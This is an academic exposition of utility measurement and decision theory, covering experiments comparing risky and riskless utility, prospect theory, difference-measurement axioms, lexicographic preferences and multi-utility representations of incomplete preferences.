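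In the traditional methods for measuring $u$, a person matches a lottery with something they find equally good. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. For a probability equivalent, the experimenter fixes the sums and varies a probability until the person is indifferent. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014) describes this pattern for a riskier bet, with a small chance of a large prize, and a safer bet, with a large chance of a modest prize. Many people choose the safer bet but give the riskier one a higher certainty equivalent. When people instead state what chance of an even larger prize would be as good as each bet, the opposite pattern is more common, in which they choose the riskier bet but give the safer one a higher probability equivalent.

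Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's tradeoff method avoids both problems by comparing two lotteries with the same probabilities, much like the bets on candidate 1. Suppose a woman has a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise gets 2,000. We lower the 2,000 to 1,000 and ask what sum $t_1$ would have to replace the 5,000 to make up for it. If she gives the 1/3 chance a weight $w$, her answer implies

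$$u(t_1)-u(5000)=\frac{1-w}{w}\,\bigl(u(2000)-u(1000)\bigr).$$

We then start from $t_1$ and ask the same question to find $t_2$, and so on. The right side never changes, so all the steps are equal in utility, whatever $w$ is. But like the strength questions, this method builds each question on the last answer.

### Four measurements of the same students

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared these methods on economics students at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan. They recruited 50 and dropped three whose answers were erratic. Each student received 150 francs, about $25, whatever they answered. The sums in the questions were hypothetical because the smallest step began at 5,000 francs (about $850), more than the experimenters could pay. They argue that smaller sums would have been pointless because utility is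 nearly a straight line over small ranges.

The students began with a tradeoff sequence of six steps. A computer found each sum by offering a series of choices and halving the remaining range each time. It repeated one choice in each series, and the students gave the same answer at least 92% of the time. For the strength questions, the computer took the first step from the student's own tradeoff sequence. It then showed two changes, such as from 5,000 to 6,800 francs and from 6,800 to 14,800, and asked which was more important to the student. The average sums, in francs, were:

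| step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tradeoffs | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
| strength of preference | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

The steps grow on both measures, so an extra franc mattered less at higher sums. The strength sequence is higher from the second step on, but none of the five differences is statistically significant (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211).

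The last 34 students also gave six certainty equivalents. Three were for lotteries with a 1/3 chance of the better outcome, and three for lotteries with a 2/3 chance. For example, they valued a 1/3 chance of the last sum in their tradeoff sequence, and otherwise 5,000 francs, at an average of 10,011 francs. If 5,000 has utility 0 and the last sum has utility 1, then by expected utility 10,011 has utility 1/3. The other lotteries used these answers as outcomes in turn. In order of size, the certainty equivalents were:

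| average sum (francs) | chance in the question | utility by expected utility | utility by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,047 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8,976 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 10,011 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 13,329 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 13,979 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 18,205 | 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Utility should rise with money, but in the third column it falls twice. Differences between the students cannot explain this. If every student maximised expected utility, each would name a smaller sum for utility 0.33 than for 0.44, so the averages would be in that order too. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because all three certainty equivalents for the 2/3 chance are too low when measured against the tradeoff sequence, each with a p-value below 0.001.

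The last column uses Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory. For lotteries with two outcomes, both gains, it coincides with rank-dependent utility, Carla's rule. Earlier studies had found that people on average give a 1/3 chance a weight of about 1/3, but a 2/3 chance a weight of only about 0.51. With these weights, each utility in the column is higher than the one above it. Abdellaoui and colleagues took the weights from those studies instead of fitting them to their own data, so they did not choose the weights to produce the agreement.

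They also fitted a curve to each student's answers under each method. Their preferred family is $u(z)=-\exp(-z^r/r)$, where $z$ is the sum divided by the student's last tradeoff sum. A smaller $r$ gives a more sharply bent curve, and at about 1.3 the curve is nearly straight. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in an earlier draft of *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, report the medians, along with those for the simpler power function $x^r$, which is straight at 1:

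| method | median $r$, preferred family | median $r$, power function |
|---|---|---|
| strength of preference | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| tradeoffs | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| certainty equivalents, 1/3 chance | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| certainty equivalents, 2/3 chance, by expected utility | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| certainty equivalents, 2/3 chance, by prospect theory | 1.30 | 0.77 |

Under expected utility, a test rejects the hypothesis that the four methods give the same curve (p = 0.001), but under prospect theory it does not (p = 0.6).

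### One scale or two

If we had asked only about the 2/3 chances and assumed expected utility, we would have found that $u$ bends much more than $v$ and attributed the difference to intrinsic risk aversion. If we had asked only about the 1/3 chances, we would have found hardly any difference. A second scale like Beth's can't explain both results, because it would be the same in both sets of questions. The average student is more like Carla. The experiment therefore counts against expected utility as a description of choice, but supports the idea that people use $v$ when they choose between gambles.

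The support for a common scale is weaker than the evidence against expected utility. A gap of 3,351 francs at the end of the two sequences was not significant, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference. The authors suggest that the students gave too much weight to the first step, which served as the yardstick for all the others. Prospect theory's fit is also imperfect, since a utility of 0.76 on the tradeoff scale corresponds to about 20,400 francs, compared with the 18,205 the students gave (p = 0.084). Answers also varied widely between students, and the analyses of individuals produced no significant results. The agreement therefore holds for the group, but any particular student may have two scales.

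The students may also have followed the same rule of thumb in both sequences, such as adding a little more each time. The tradeoff questions always came first, and the strength questions started from the first tradeoff answer. Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that certainty equivalents require a different kind of answer, so a rule of thumb would be unlikely to give the same curve there. According to the 2005 draft, the students also stated what chance of each sum in their tradeoff sequence would be as good as a 0.75 chance of the last one. But these answers partly disagreed with the other methods under expected utility, and disagreed more under prospect theory. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people who answer in probabilities focus too much on probabilities. That is plausible, given the opposite errors of certainty and probability equivalents, but they offered the explanation only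 after seeing the result.

Earlier researchers had reported that risky and riskless utility differ, but nearly all of them assumed expected utility when they analysed the gambles. As Abdellaoui and colleagues recount, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found in 1983 that different ways of measuring risky utility differed from one another about as much as they differed from riskless utility. The reported gap between $u$ and $v$ is therefore poor evidence for two scales. In 1999, Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder compared strengths of preference with certainty equivalents for time spent with migraine, and they too found that the two gave similar results under prospect theory.

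Schmidt and Zank (2013), in *Chance Theory*, still argue for two functions. They point out that people violate expected utility much less often when nothing on offer is completely certain. They also cite experiments in which people valued a lottery at less than its worst prize. In their theory, a lottery with worst outcome $x_0$ has the value

$$v(x_0)+\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i-x_0),$$

so one function applies to what the person is sure to get and another to what she may get on top. Prospect theory can also explain the first finding, if the weight of a chance rises steeply just before certainty. The second finding contradicts the formula itself, which never values a lottery below its worst outcome. The theory also gives no reason why the tradeoff and strength sequences should agree, because the first would measure $u$ and the second $v$.

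### What reported strengths respond to

The comparison of scales depends on how accurately people report strength of preference. Butler and colleagues studied such reports in 138 people at the University of East Anglia, who each made 100 choices between lotteries. One choice, picked at random, determined each person's payment, which averaged £10.25. Participants chose by moving a slider towards the lottery they preferred, moving it further to report a stronger preference. Labels ran from "slightly better" to "very much better". The reports show how people use such a scale, but they don't measure $v$ because they are about strength of preference between lotteries.

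In some pairs one lottery was plainly better. When the choice was between a 15% chance of £15 and the same chance of £16, 39 of 68 people rated the second only slightly better. That number fell to 15 when the better prize was £25. Reported strength of preference also rose when the experimenters raised the better lottery's chance of winning instead of its prize, and all eight such comparisons were significant at the 1% level. Even people in separate groups, who saw different lotteries, reported stronger preferences where the improvement was larger.

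The layout also affected how often people favoured the worse lottery. They did so in about 1.4% of responses when the screen showed the winning numbers of the two lotteries side by side, and in about 10% when it showed them at opposite ends. Some people also seem to have reported how sure they were of a preference instead of how strong it was. Twelve of the 68 rated the 15% chance of £16 "very much better" than the same chance of £15, presumably because they had no doubt that it was better. People moved the slider all the way 1,359 times, and 883 of those were in pairs like this. In later studies, the researchers found that an example explaining the distinction helped.

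A more serious problem appeared when people compared each of two bets with a sum for certain. The riskier bet offered a 25% chance of £40 and the safer one a 90% chance of £10. On a scale from 1 to 8, where higher numbers favour the bet, the averages were:

| | riskier bet | safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| compared with £8 for certain | 4.02 | 3.69 |
| compared with £4 for certain | 4.77 | 5.60 |

The riskier bet seems the greater improvement when both bets are judged against £8, but the safer bet does when they are judged against £4. This violates separability, so no value differences can fit these averages. Butler and colleagues attribute the pattern to random variation in people's judgements, which is larger for some pairs than for others. The safer bet resembles a certain sum, so people notice more clearly how changing the sum it is compared with affects the comparison. Sums of money are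 easier to compare with each other than with lotteries, so the strength questions in the French experiment may avoid the problem, but comparisons of jobs or houses may not.

The reports are also relevant to Sarin's bridging condition, under which whatever the options have in common doesn't affect a comparison of changes. Take a 50% chance of £12 and a 10% chance of £25. If we replace a 50% chance of nothing with a 50% chance of £25 in both, we get an even chance of £25 or £12, and a 60% chance of £25. Under the condition, the strength of preference should stay the same. About nine in ten people preferred the first lottery in both pairs, but their preference was much stronger in the second pair (2.32, compared with 3.61 in the first pair, where 1 is the strongest preference for the first lottery).

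Butler and colleagues count this against expected utility, but people like Beth can obey expected utility in every choice and still violate Sarin's condition. Other pairs of lotteries provide clearer evidence against it. Only 21% preferred a 50% chance of £12 to a 40% chance of £25, but after the same replacement 66% preferred the safer lottery. Anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the same way in both pairs.

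Careless choices could produce such a shift. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this explanation for two standard violations of expected utility in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. In these violations, people's choices change when the experimenter either scales down all the chances of winning or replaces a part that both lotteries share. Using a method that does not depend on a particular model of choice or random error, they found systematic preferences that noise cannot explain.

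### Gerasimou's objections

Gerasimou accepts that people can say which of two improvements is greater, but denies that these judgements have to match differences on a scale. Consider four options, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, from best to worst. Someone might judge that

$$ab \succ bc \succ cd \quad\text{but}\quad bd \succ ac.$$

These judgements violate concatenation, so no scale fits them. Gerasimou still thinks they are reasonable, and proposes a model that gives a number to each pair of options instead of each option. In this model, an improvement made up of two steps must be at least as great as either step, but need not equal their sum.

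Gerasimou also repeats an objection by the economist Kaushik Basu. On a cardinal scale whose values form an interval, a person who can compare differences can also compare differences between differences, and so on without end. Nobody seems able to do that. As with exact ratios, the reply is that the person need never make these comparisons herself.

*Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* cites experiments by Antoinette Baujard and colleagues in which voters rated candidates numerically and the results depended on the rating scale they used. It also quotes a comparison from psychology of human perception to a pan balance, which shows which of two things is heavier but not how much either weighs.

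The objection to ratings is good, but it doesn't apply to the French experiment, where the students only had to say which of two changes mattered more. A pan balance can in fact measure weight, if we count how many equal objects balance a heavier one. This works because weights add when objects are combined, so the disagreement is about concatenation.

The strength questions did not test that axiom, because the students compared single steps with the first step and nobody asked them whether the first two steps together equalled the next two. There is some indirect evidence on the axiom for the scale derived from choices. Under prospect theory, the certainty equivalent of a 1/3 chance of the last sum should lie two steps up a six-step sequence, but only if two steps add up to a third of the whole. The students gave 10,011 francs, which did not differ significantly from the 11,002 at the second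 step (p = 0.146). To test the strength judgements, one could ask a student whose answers matched the averages whether going from 5,000 to 11,482 francs is as great an improvement as going from 11,482 to 19,268.

The averages for the two bets conflict with Gerasimou's model as much as with a cardinal scale, because the model's axioms imply separability. If reported strengths depend on which options are easy to compare, giving up addition will not be enough to explain them.

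### From a description of choice to advice

The French students valued a gamble with a 2/3 chance of about 26,800 francs and a 1/3 chance of 5,000 at roughly 13,300 francs. On their tradeoff scale, the sum with utility 2/3 is about 18,000 francs. An adviser who trusts that scale and accepts expected utility would tell them they undervalue the gamble by about 4,700 francs.

This advice treats the weight of 0.51 as a mistake. The experiment shows that people use such a weight, but not that they would give it up after thinking about it. A student who says she misjudged what a 2/3 chance is worth has a reason to follow the adviser. But a student who understands the chance and still wants to give more weight to the bad outcome is rejecting independence, and evidence about how other people choose cannot show whether she is right to do so.

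The measurements do matter to an adviser who has already accepted expected utility. Doctors and health economists often measure utilities with gambles and then use those utilities for other decisions, such as how to divide treatment between older and younger patients. If the gambles involve high probabilities and the analysis assumes expected utility, part of the apparent decline in the value of health may come from probability weighting, an error that tradeoff questions avoid.

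The two scales match only in group averages, so the adviser also has to check the person seeking advice. She can measure that person's $v$ with strength questions and $u$ with two sets of gambles, one with low probabilities and one with high. If both sets give the same $u$ and it differs from $v$, the person resembles Beth, and the adviser must ask which scale the person wants to follow when choosing. If the two sets give different $u$, no single $u$ fits the person's choices, and the person must first decide whether to keep her weights.

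## What remains when an axiom on differences fails

An adviser who tries to measure a client's $v$ will rarely get answers that satisfy all five axioms on differences. How much this matters depends on which axiom fails. If the client violates sign reversal or concatenation, no value function fits her judgements. A set of value functions doesn't help, because each one would have to obey both axioms, so she must withdraw a judgement. If solvability, the Archimedean axiom or completeness fails, she may be able to keep every judgement, but they may determine something weaker than a single scale of real numbers.

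### Too few outcomes

Most finite sets of outcomes violate solvability, so we can't build a scale by counting equal steps. A scale may still exist, and Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives the exact condition. Suppose a woman has compared every pair of changes. We take any list of her judgements, write each one as an inequality between differences in $v$, and add them up. If all the values cancel, none of the judgements in the list can be strict, because a single strict one would make the sum $0 > 0$. A finite set has a scale if and only if her judgements pass this test for lists of every length.

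The woman who judged the step from £25 to £70 too great fails the test with a list of three judgements. Anyone who passes must have a scale. This follows from the standard result that if a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, some of the inequalities, repeated as often as necessary, add up to a contradiction.

Whether the scale is unique depends on how many changes a person judges exactly equal. Suppose the possible outcomes are £0, £10, £25 and £70. She judges the first two steps equal, and also judges that going from £0 to £25 is as great an improvement as going from £25 to £70. The three steps must then be in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the four sums have values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Solvability fails because the outcomes don't include £45, the sum she would consider as great an improvement on £25 as £10 is on £0, but the scale is still unique. In general,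 a unique scale for $n$ steps requires $n-1$ independent equalities. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines which sequences of steps such equalities can determine.

Such cases are rare in practice because they require exact equalities between steps of different sizes. With only inequalities, each value usually has a range, as £10 did when the only other sums were £0 and £45.

### Outcomes with infinite priority

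The Archimedean axiom excludes people who give one concern infinite priority over another. Suppose a woman cares first about avoiding ruin and only then about money. We can give each outcome an ordered list of two numbers. The first is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else. The second is the sum's value on her money scale, or 0 for ruin. To rank two outcomes, we compare their first numbers, and compare the second only if the first are equal, much as a dictionary orders words. Such preferences are called lexicographic.

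Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utility still holds without the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom if utilities can be lists of numbers. With finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list so that the person ranks lotteries by their lists of expected values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered such utilities, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts.

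The woman would rank these three lotteries C, B, A:

| lottery | chance of ruin | otherwise | expected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | £70 | (0.990, 0.990) |
| B | 0.9% | £10 | (0.991, 0.248) |
| C | 0.9% | £45 | (0.991, 0.743) |

She rejects A, however much money it offers, because its chance of ruin is higher. B and C have the same chance of ruin, so she chooses between them by the money they offer. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives a similar example based on work by John Chipman. Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching a target level of wealth, and suggested that this could explain why the same person may both gamble and buy insurance.

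Blume and colleagues sketch a geometrical proof of Hausner's theorem. With $n$ outcomes, a lottery has $n-1$ free probabilities, so we can treat it as a point in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The directions from worse lotteries to better ones form a cone. Some flat surface through the tip of the cone has the whole cone on one side, although part of the cone may lie within the surface. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the first utility function. Moves within the surface don't change that function's expected value, so we repeat the argument there to find the second function. Each round removes at least one dimension, so the list never needs more than $n-1$ functions. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite too.

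These lists are less unique than an ordinary scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a version of the theorem in which we can change the unit and zero of each entry, and also add any multiple of the entries before it. In the example, we could enter −100 for ruin in the second place instead of 0. The second expectation would fall by 0.9 for both B and C, so C would still be better than B. It would fall by 1 for A, but A is already worse on the first entry. The second entry still measures differences between sums of money, but its distance between ruin and £0 has no meaning.

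Shakerinava and colleagues also show how continuity fails when an outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose any chance of a disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. We mix the disaster with a good safe lottery and compare the mixture with a less good safe lottery. The mixture is worse if it contains any chance of disaster and better if it contains none, so the two are never equally good. If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, two entries are enough.

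Comparisons of improvements alone may not reveal this kind of priority. If the only outcomes are ruin and the five sums, a single scale that puts ruin at −100 represents every comparison correctly. Escaping ruin is always a greater improvement than gaining money, and any two escapes differ only by the sums she escapes to. No finite set of outcomes can violate the Archimedean axiom, because every standard sequence in it is finite. The priority appears in her gambles, where the chance of ruin can be as small as we like. On the single scale, A has an expected value of −0.01 and B about −0.65, so the scale wrongly ranks A above B. Putting ruin at −1,000 would reverse this ranking, but the same problem would arise for another pair of lotteries with closer chances of ruin.

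Fishburn (1971) derives Hausner's theorem from a similar distinction between kinds of difference. He sorts preference intervals into classes, and the order of the classes explains the order of the entries. Here, moves that change the chance of ruin form one class, and moves that change only the money form another.

Blume and colleagues report Marcel Richter's criticism that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people's preferences satisfy it. But a person who crosses a busy road to collect £70 accepts a slightly higher chance of death, so avoiding death cannot have infinite priority for her. And if she has to estimate the chances of ruin, two options will almost never have exactly the same estimate, so the second entry will hardly ever affect her choice. For most people, death or ruin seems better described as a very large finite loss.

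### Imprecise judgements

Completeness fails more often, because people cannot always tell which of two improvements is greater. Fishburn doubts that many people could name exactly one sum that lies halfway in value between \$0 and \$100,000. Two improvements aren't necessarily equal just because a person can't say which is greater.

Suppose a woman can't tell the step from £0 to £10 apart from the step from £10 to £25, or from the step from £10 to £26. But she is sure that the step from £10 to £26 is better than the step to £25. If we recorded "can't tell" as "equal", her judgements would violate weak order, because both steps from £10 would equal the step from £0 but not each other.

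Fishburn's solution is to use only the strict judgements. For a finite set, Ernest Adams had proved that some function $u$ satisfies

$$ab \succ cd \quad\text{implies}\quad u(a)-u(b) > u(c)-u(d)$$

if and only if no list of strict judgements cancels when we add them up. The implication goes only one way. A difference may be greater on the scale even though she never judged it so. Her recorded judgements don't even have to be transitive, since she may have compared the first change with the second and the second with the third without comparing the first with the third.

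In an exercise, Fishburn also gives a condition for a scale with a threshold, on which she judges $ab$ greater than $cd$ exactly when

$$u(a)-u(b) > u(c)-u(d)+1.$$

The values 0, 10, 19.4 and 20.6 for £0, £10, £25 and £26 fit the woman's judgements. The step from £0 to £10 is then 10, the step from £10 to £25 is 9.4, and the step from £10 to £26 is 10.6. The last two steps each differ from the first by less than 1, but they differ from each other by 1.2.

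The one-way version is useful for checking whether her judgements are consistent, but it is a poor basis for advice because many functions usually satisfy it. An adviser who picks one of them supplies comparisons she never made.

### A set of scales

Pivato avoids this arbitrary choice by using a set of utility functions. In a multi-utility representation, one change is at least as great an improvement as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as large an increase in utility. If some functions give the first change a larger increase and others give the second a larger one, the person has made no judgement between them.

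Pivato starts from a relation on changes that is transitive and counts each change as equal to itself, but may leave some pairs uncompared. It must also satisfy three axioms. Inversion is the same as sign reversal, and the first concatenation axiom is the one Krantz and his co-authors use. The second concatenation axiom matches the parts of the two changes in the opposite order:

$$ab \succsim b'c' \ \text{ and }\ bc \succsim a'b' \quad\text{imply}\quad ac \succsim a'c'.$$

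So it doesn't matter which part of an improvement comes first. Krantz and his co-authors didn't need to assume this, because their other axioms produce a numerical scale, and numbers can be added in any order. Pivato calls a relation that satisfies all three axioms a difference preorder.

The three axioms are not enough for a multi-utility representation. Suppose a woman will win one of three bicycles or one of three guitars. She judges the step from the worst bicycle to the middle one to be as great an improvement as the step from the middle one to the best, and likewise for the guitars. She also judges that going from the worst bicycle to the best is a greater improvement than going from the worst guitar to the best. She has never compared a single bicycle step with a single guitar step, and the axioms don't imply a comparison between them. But if a function that fits her judgements gives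 each bicycle step the value $s$ and each guitar step the value $t$, then $2s\geq 2t$, so $s\geq t$. All such functions therefore agree on a comparison she hasn't made, so no set of functions can represent exactly her judgements.

Pivato therefore adds two conditions.

- Solvability: for any change and any starting outcome, some outcome lies exactly that change away. This is stronger than the earlier version of solvability. The five sums violate it because no sum lies one step above £70.
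- Divisibility: if several equal steps add up to an improvement, each step is an improvement.

Divisibility holds automatically when comparisons are complete, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers, and a person compares two changes only if their sizes differ by an even number, in which case she ranks the larger change higher. She ranks going from 0 to 1 equal to going from 1 to 2, and going from 0 to 2 above no change. But she can't compare going from 0 to 1 with no change, because their sizes differ by an odd number.

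Pivato's main theorem is that a set of functions can represent a relation exactly when the relation embeds in a solvable and divisible difference preorder. Embedding places the relation's outcomes in a larger set without adding or removing any comparison between the original changes. The larger set matters because a small one may contain too few equal steps for divisibility to exclude anything. The six prizes satisfy divisibility on their own, but if we added enough outcomes for solvability, we could build a sequence in which each step is the difference between a bicycle step and a guitar step. Two such steps would add up to an improvement, so by divisibility one step would be an improvement, and the missing comparison would follow.

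One direction of the theorem is easy. Given a set of functions, we can describe each outcome by the values they give it. Among all possible descriptions, we can add any change to any starting point, and if several equal steps add up to a gain for every function, then each step is also a gain for every function.

For the other direction, solvability lets us apply the same change anywhere, so we can add changes together. The second concatenation axiom lets us add them in any order. The changes therefore behave like numbers, except that some pairs are not ranked. Divisibility guarantees that this partial order is the intersection of all its complete extensions that respect addition. Each of these extensions gives one utility function.

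### Utilities that are not real numbers

The values in Pivato's theorem belong to a linearly ordered abelian group. This is any system whose elements we can add, subtract and rank completely, and where adding the same element to two others never changes their ranking. The real numbers form such a group, and so do lists of numbers in dictionary order.

The proof requires this generality because a complete extension may give one thing infinite priority. As we saw, no single real-valued scale can represent a person who gives one good infinite priority over a second, if both can take any real value. A set of real-valued functions can't represent her either. Each function would have to assign any number of units of the second good, however large, no more value than one unit of the first. Every function would therefore assign the second good zero value, although she cares about it. A function whose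 values are lists can represent her.

Pivato takes no position on whether people can or should have such priorities, but wants the theory to allow them. A solvable relation has a single utility function with values in some ordered group exactly when it is a complete difference preorder, so this result needs no Archimedean axiom. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) likewise uses sets of functions for incomplete values and ordered lists for discontinuous ones.

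### Goods that a person cannot trade off

Pivato's simplest example concerns several goods that a person cannot weigh against one another. One change is then at least as great an improvement as another exactly when it adds at least as much of every good. Suppose someone judges jobs by salary and days of holiday:

| change of job | salary | holiday |
|---|---|---|
| first | +£4,000 | +5 days |
| second | +£3,000 | +2 days |
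| third | +£6,000 | +1 day |

The first change is a greater improvement than the second, but she can't compare either of them with the third. Two functions represent her judgements, one measuring salary and the other holiday. The set is not unique. We could add a function that values a day of holiday at £500, because it ranks changes the same way as the other two whenever they agree.

Pivato distinguishes two reasons for gaps like these. On the epistemic account, one change really is greater, but the person lacks the information to tell. She should then accept any comparison shared by every complete extension of her judgements, such as the one between the bicycle and guitar steps. On the metaphysical account, some changes have no true order, so she has less reason to fill the gap. Pivato proves that any set of at least 24 outcomes has a difference preorder that no complete difference preorder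 extends without losing some of its strict comparisons. Such a relation must contain a mistake on the epistemic account, but may be correct on the metaphysical one.

Under either account, someone who plans to use expected utility should find the bicycle comparison uncontroversial, because every utility function that fits her judgements treats the bicycle step as at least as great. She can refuse the comparison only if she refuses to use utility functions.

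### Utilities measured with error

Another of Pivato's examples starts from a measured utility $u$ that may be wrong by up to ε at each outcome. The change from $b$ to $a$ certainly exceeds the change from $d$ to $c$ if

$$\bigl(u(a)-u(b)\bigr)-\bigl(u(c)-u(d)\bigr)>4\varepsilon.$$

The factor is four because the comparison uses four measurements. In the worst case, $u(a)$ and $u(d)$ are each too high by ε, and $u(b)$ and $u(c)$ are each too low by ε. The errors then add up, exaggerating the difference between the two changes by 4ε.

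On the scale that gives £0, £10, £25, £45 and £70 the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the increase from £25 to £70 is 0.25 larger than the increase from £0 to £10. If ε is 0.05, the errors can change this difference by at most 0.2, so they can't reverse the order of the two increases. If ε is 0.07, they can change it by up to 0.28, which is enough to reverse the order. For example, the true values might be −0.07 for £0, 0.32 for £10, 0.57 for £25 and 0.93 for £70. The increase from £0 to £10 would then be 0.39, and the increase from £25 to £70 would be only 0.36.

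Pivato applies the 4ε margin to every comparison between different changes, but this is sometimes too strict. If two changes start from the same outcome, any error there cancels. Even with ε at 0.07, going from £0 to £25 is certainly a greater improvement than going from £0 to £10, because only the errors at £10 and £25 matter, and they add up to at most 0.14. The same holds if two changes end at the same outcome. The rule also doesn't rank staying at £0 against staying at £10, although Pivato proves that any difference preorder must treat them as equal.

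Both problems disappear if we use the set of all functions that differ from $u$ by at most ε at each outcome, and accept a comparison exactly when all of these functions agree on it. This set represents the corrected rule, which requires a margin of 4ε for four different outcomes and only 2ε when the changes share a start or an end. Fishburn's threshold, in contrast, is the same for every comparison. Pivato mistakenly offers the set as the representation of the 4ε rule.

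### The cone of admissible utilities

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same judgements, so we might prefer to use the largest set, which contains every admissible utility, meaning every utility function that agrees with all the recorded comparisons. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes the shape of this set for a person who has given only ordinal comparisons.

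Aryal's construction resembles bookkeeping. We write $[a]$ for one unit of outcome $a$ and allow formal sums such as $2[a]-3[b]$. The move from $b$ to $a$ is the entry $[a]-[b]$, which is favourable if $a$ is at least as good as $b$. Sums of favourable entries are also favourable. We treat two sums as the same if adding favourable entries can turn each into the other, and we treat an entry as zero if some positive multiple of it is zero. Aryal calls the result the ledger group. Allowing fractions of entries turns it into a vector space, in which the favourable entries form a cone.

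A utility function assigns a value to every outcome, and therefore to every entry. It is admissible if no favourable entry has a negative value. The admissible functions also form a cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another admissible function. This cone is the dual of the first cone.

With finitely many outcomes, the dual cone is polyhedral, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define it. The walker's three outcomes are miserable, comfortable and very comfortable. Apart from an added constant, every admissible function on them is a positive combination of two extreme ones, with values (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For example, the scale (0, 0.6, 1) is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Aryal proves that in the finite case, one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the cone gives it at least as high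 a value.

The ledger introduces hardly any cardinal information, although Aryal writes that it introduces cardinal content because we can add and subtract entries before giving them numbers. By Aryal's own factorisation theorem, the admissible functions are all the functions that respect the order of the outcomes. The comfortable walk can have any value from 0 to 1, so both walkers' scales are in the cone even though they lead to opposite decisions about the umbrella. All the functions compare two differences in the same way only when the ranking already settles the comparison, such as when one improvement includes another.

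In an example with two goods, Aryal obtains a more specific set of functions, the weighted sums $\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2$ with nonnegative weights, because Aryal allows only linear functions. The function $x_1^3+x_2$ is also continuous and respects the ranking, but it implies quite different comparisons between differences in the first good. The cardinal information therefore comes from the restriction, not from the person's preferences.

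Aryal also mistakenly counts $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$ as admissible for lexicographic preferences when both weights are positive. With both weights equal to 1, two units of the second good would rank above one unit of the first, but a person who gives the first good priority prefers the one unit of the first. The only linear functions that respect her ranking give the second good no weight.

We can put real cardinal information into the construction by adding difference comparisons. If a person judges that $ab\succsim cd$, we count the entry

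$$[a]-[b]-[c]+[d]$$

as favourable. Suppose the outcomes are £0, £10 and £45, and a woman judges that the second step is at least as great as the first. The extreme functions are then (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), so £10 can have any value from 0 to 0.5. If her judgement is strict, we also exclude the functions that make the two steps equal. Each new comparison adds another linear inequality, so the cone stays polyhedral. An exact equality adds an inequality in each direction. Once only one function remains, apart from its unit and zero, the woman has a cardinal scale.

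## Incomplete preferences between lotteries

A person's preferences between lotteries can be incomplete too. The third walker, who can only place a comfortable walk between 7.5 and 9 on the scale from 0 to 10, still takes her umbrella at a 0.3 chance of rain. If the chance is 0.2, going without it is worth 8, which falls within that range, so she has no preference either way. Her preferences violate completeness, but they can still satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence.

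Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, both as a requirement of rationality and as a description of people. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of the 104 people asked to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude from such results that people lack a clear preference between some options.

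### From one utility function to a set

Write $E_u(p)$ for the expected utility of lottery $p$ under the function $u$. Aumann looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the person has:

$$p\succ q \ \text{ implies }\ E_u(p)>E_u(q), \qquad p\sim q \ \text{ implies }\ E_u(p)=E_u(q).$$

One suitable utility function for the walker assigns 8 to the comfortable walk. If she maximises its expectation, she will never choose an option when she prefers another one on offer. But she will also follow the function where she has no preference. At a 0.15 chance of rain, she would leave the umbrella at home, though she is undecided. In his 1964 correction, Aumann says that one of the original theorems is false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger Archimedean assumption.

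Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of functions to represent the gaps as well. Suppose $\succsim$ is transitive, counts every lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfies independence. Suppose it is also continuous, in the sense that if $p_n\succsim q_n$ all along two convergent sequences of lotteries, the same holds for their limits. Then there is a set $U$ of continuous utility functions such that

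$$p\succsim q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E_u(p)\geq E_u(q)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

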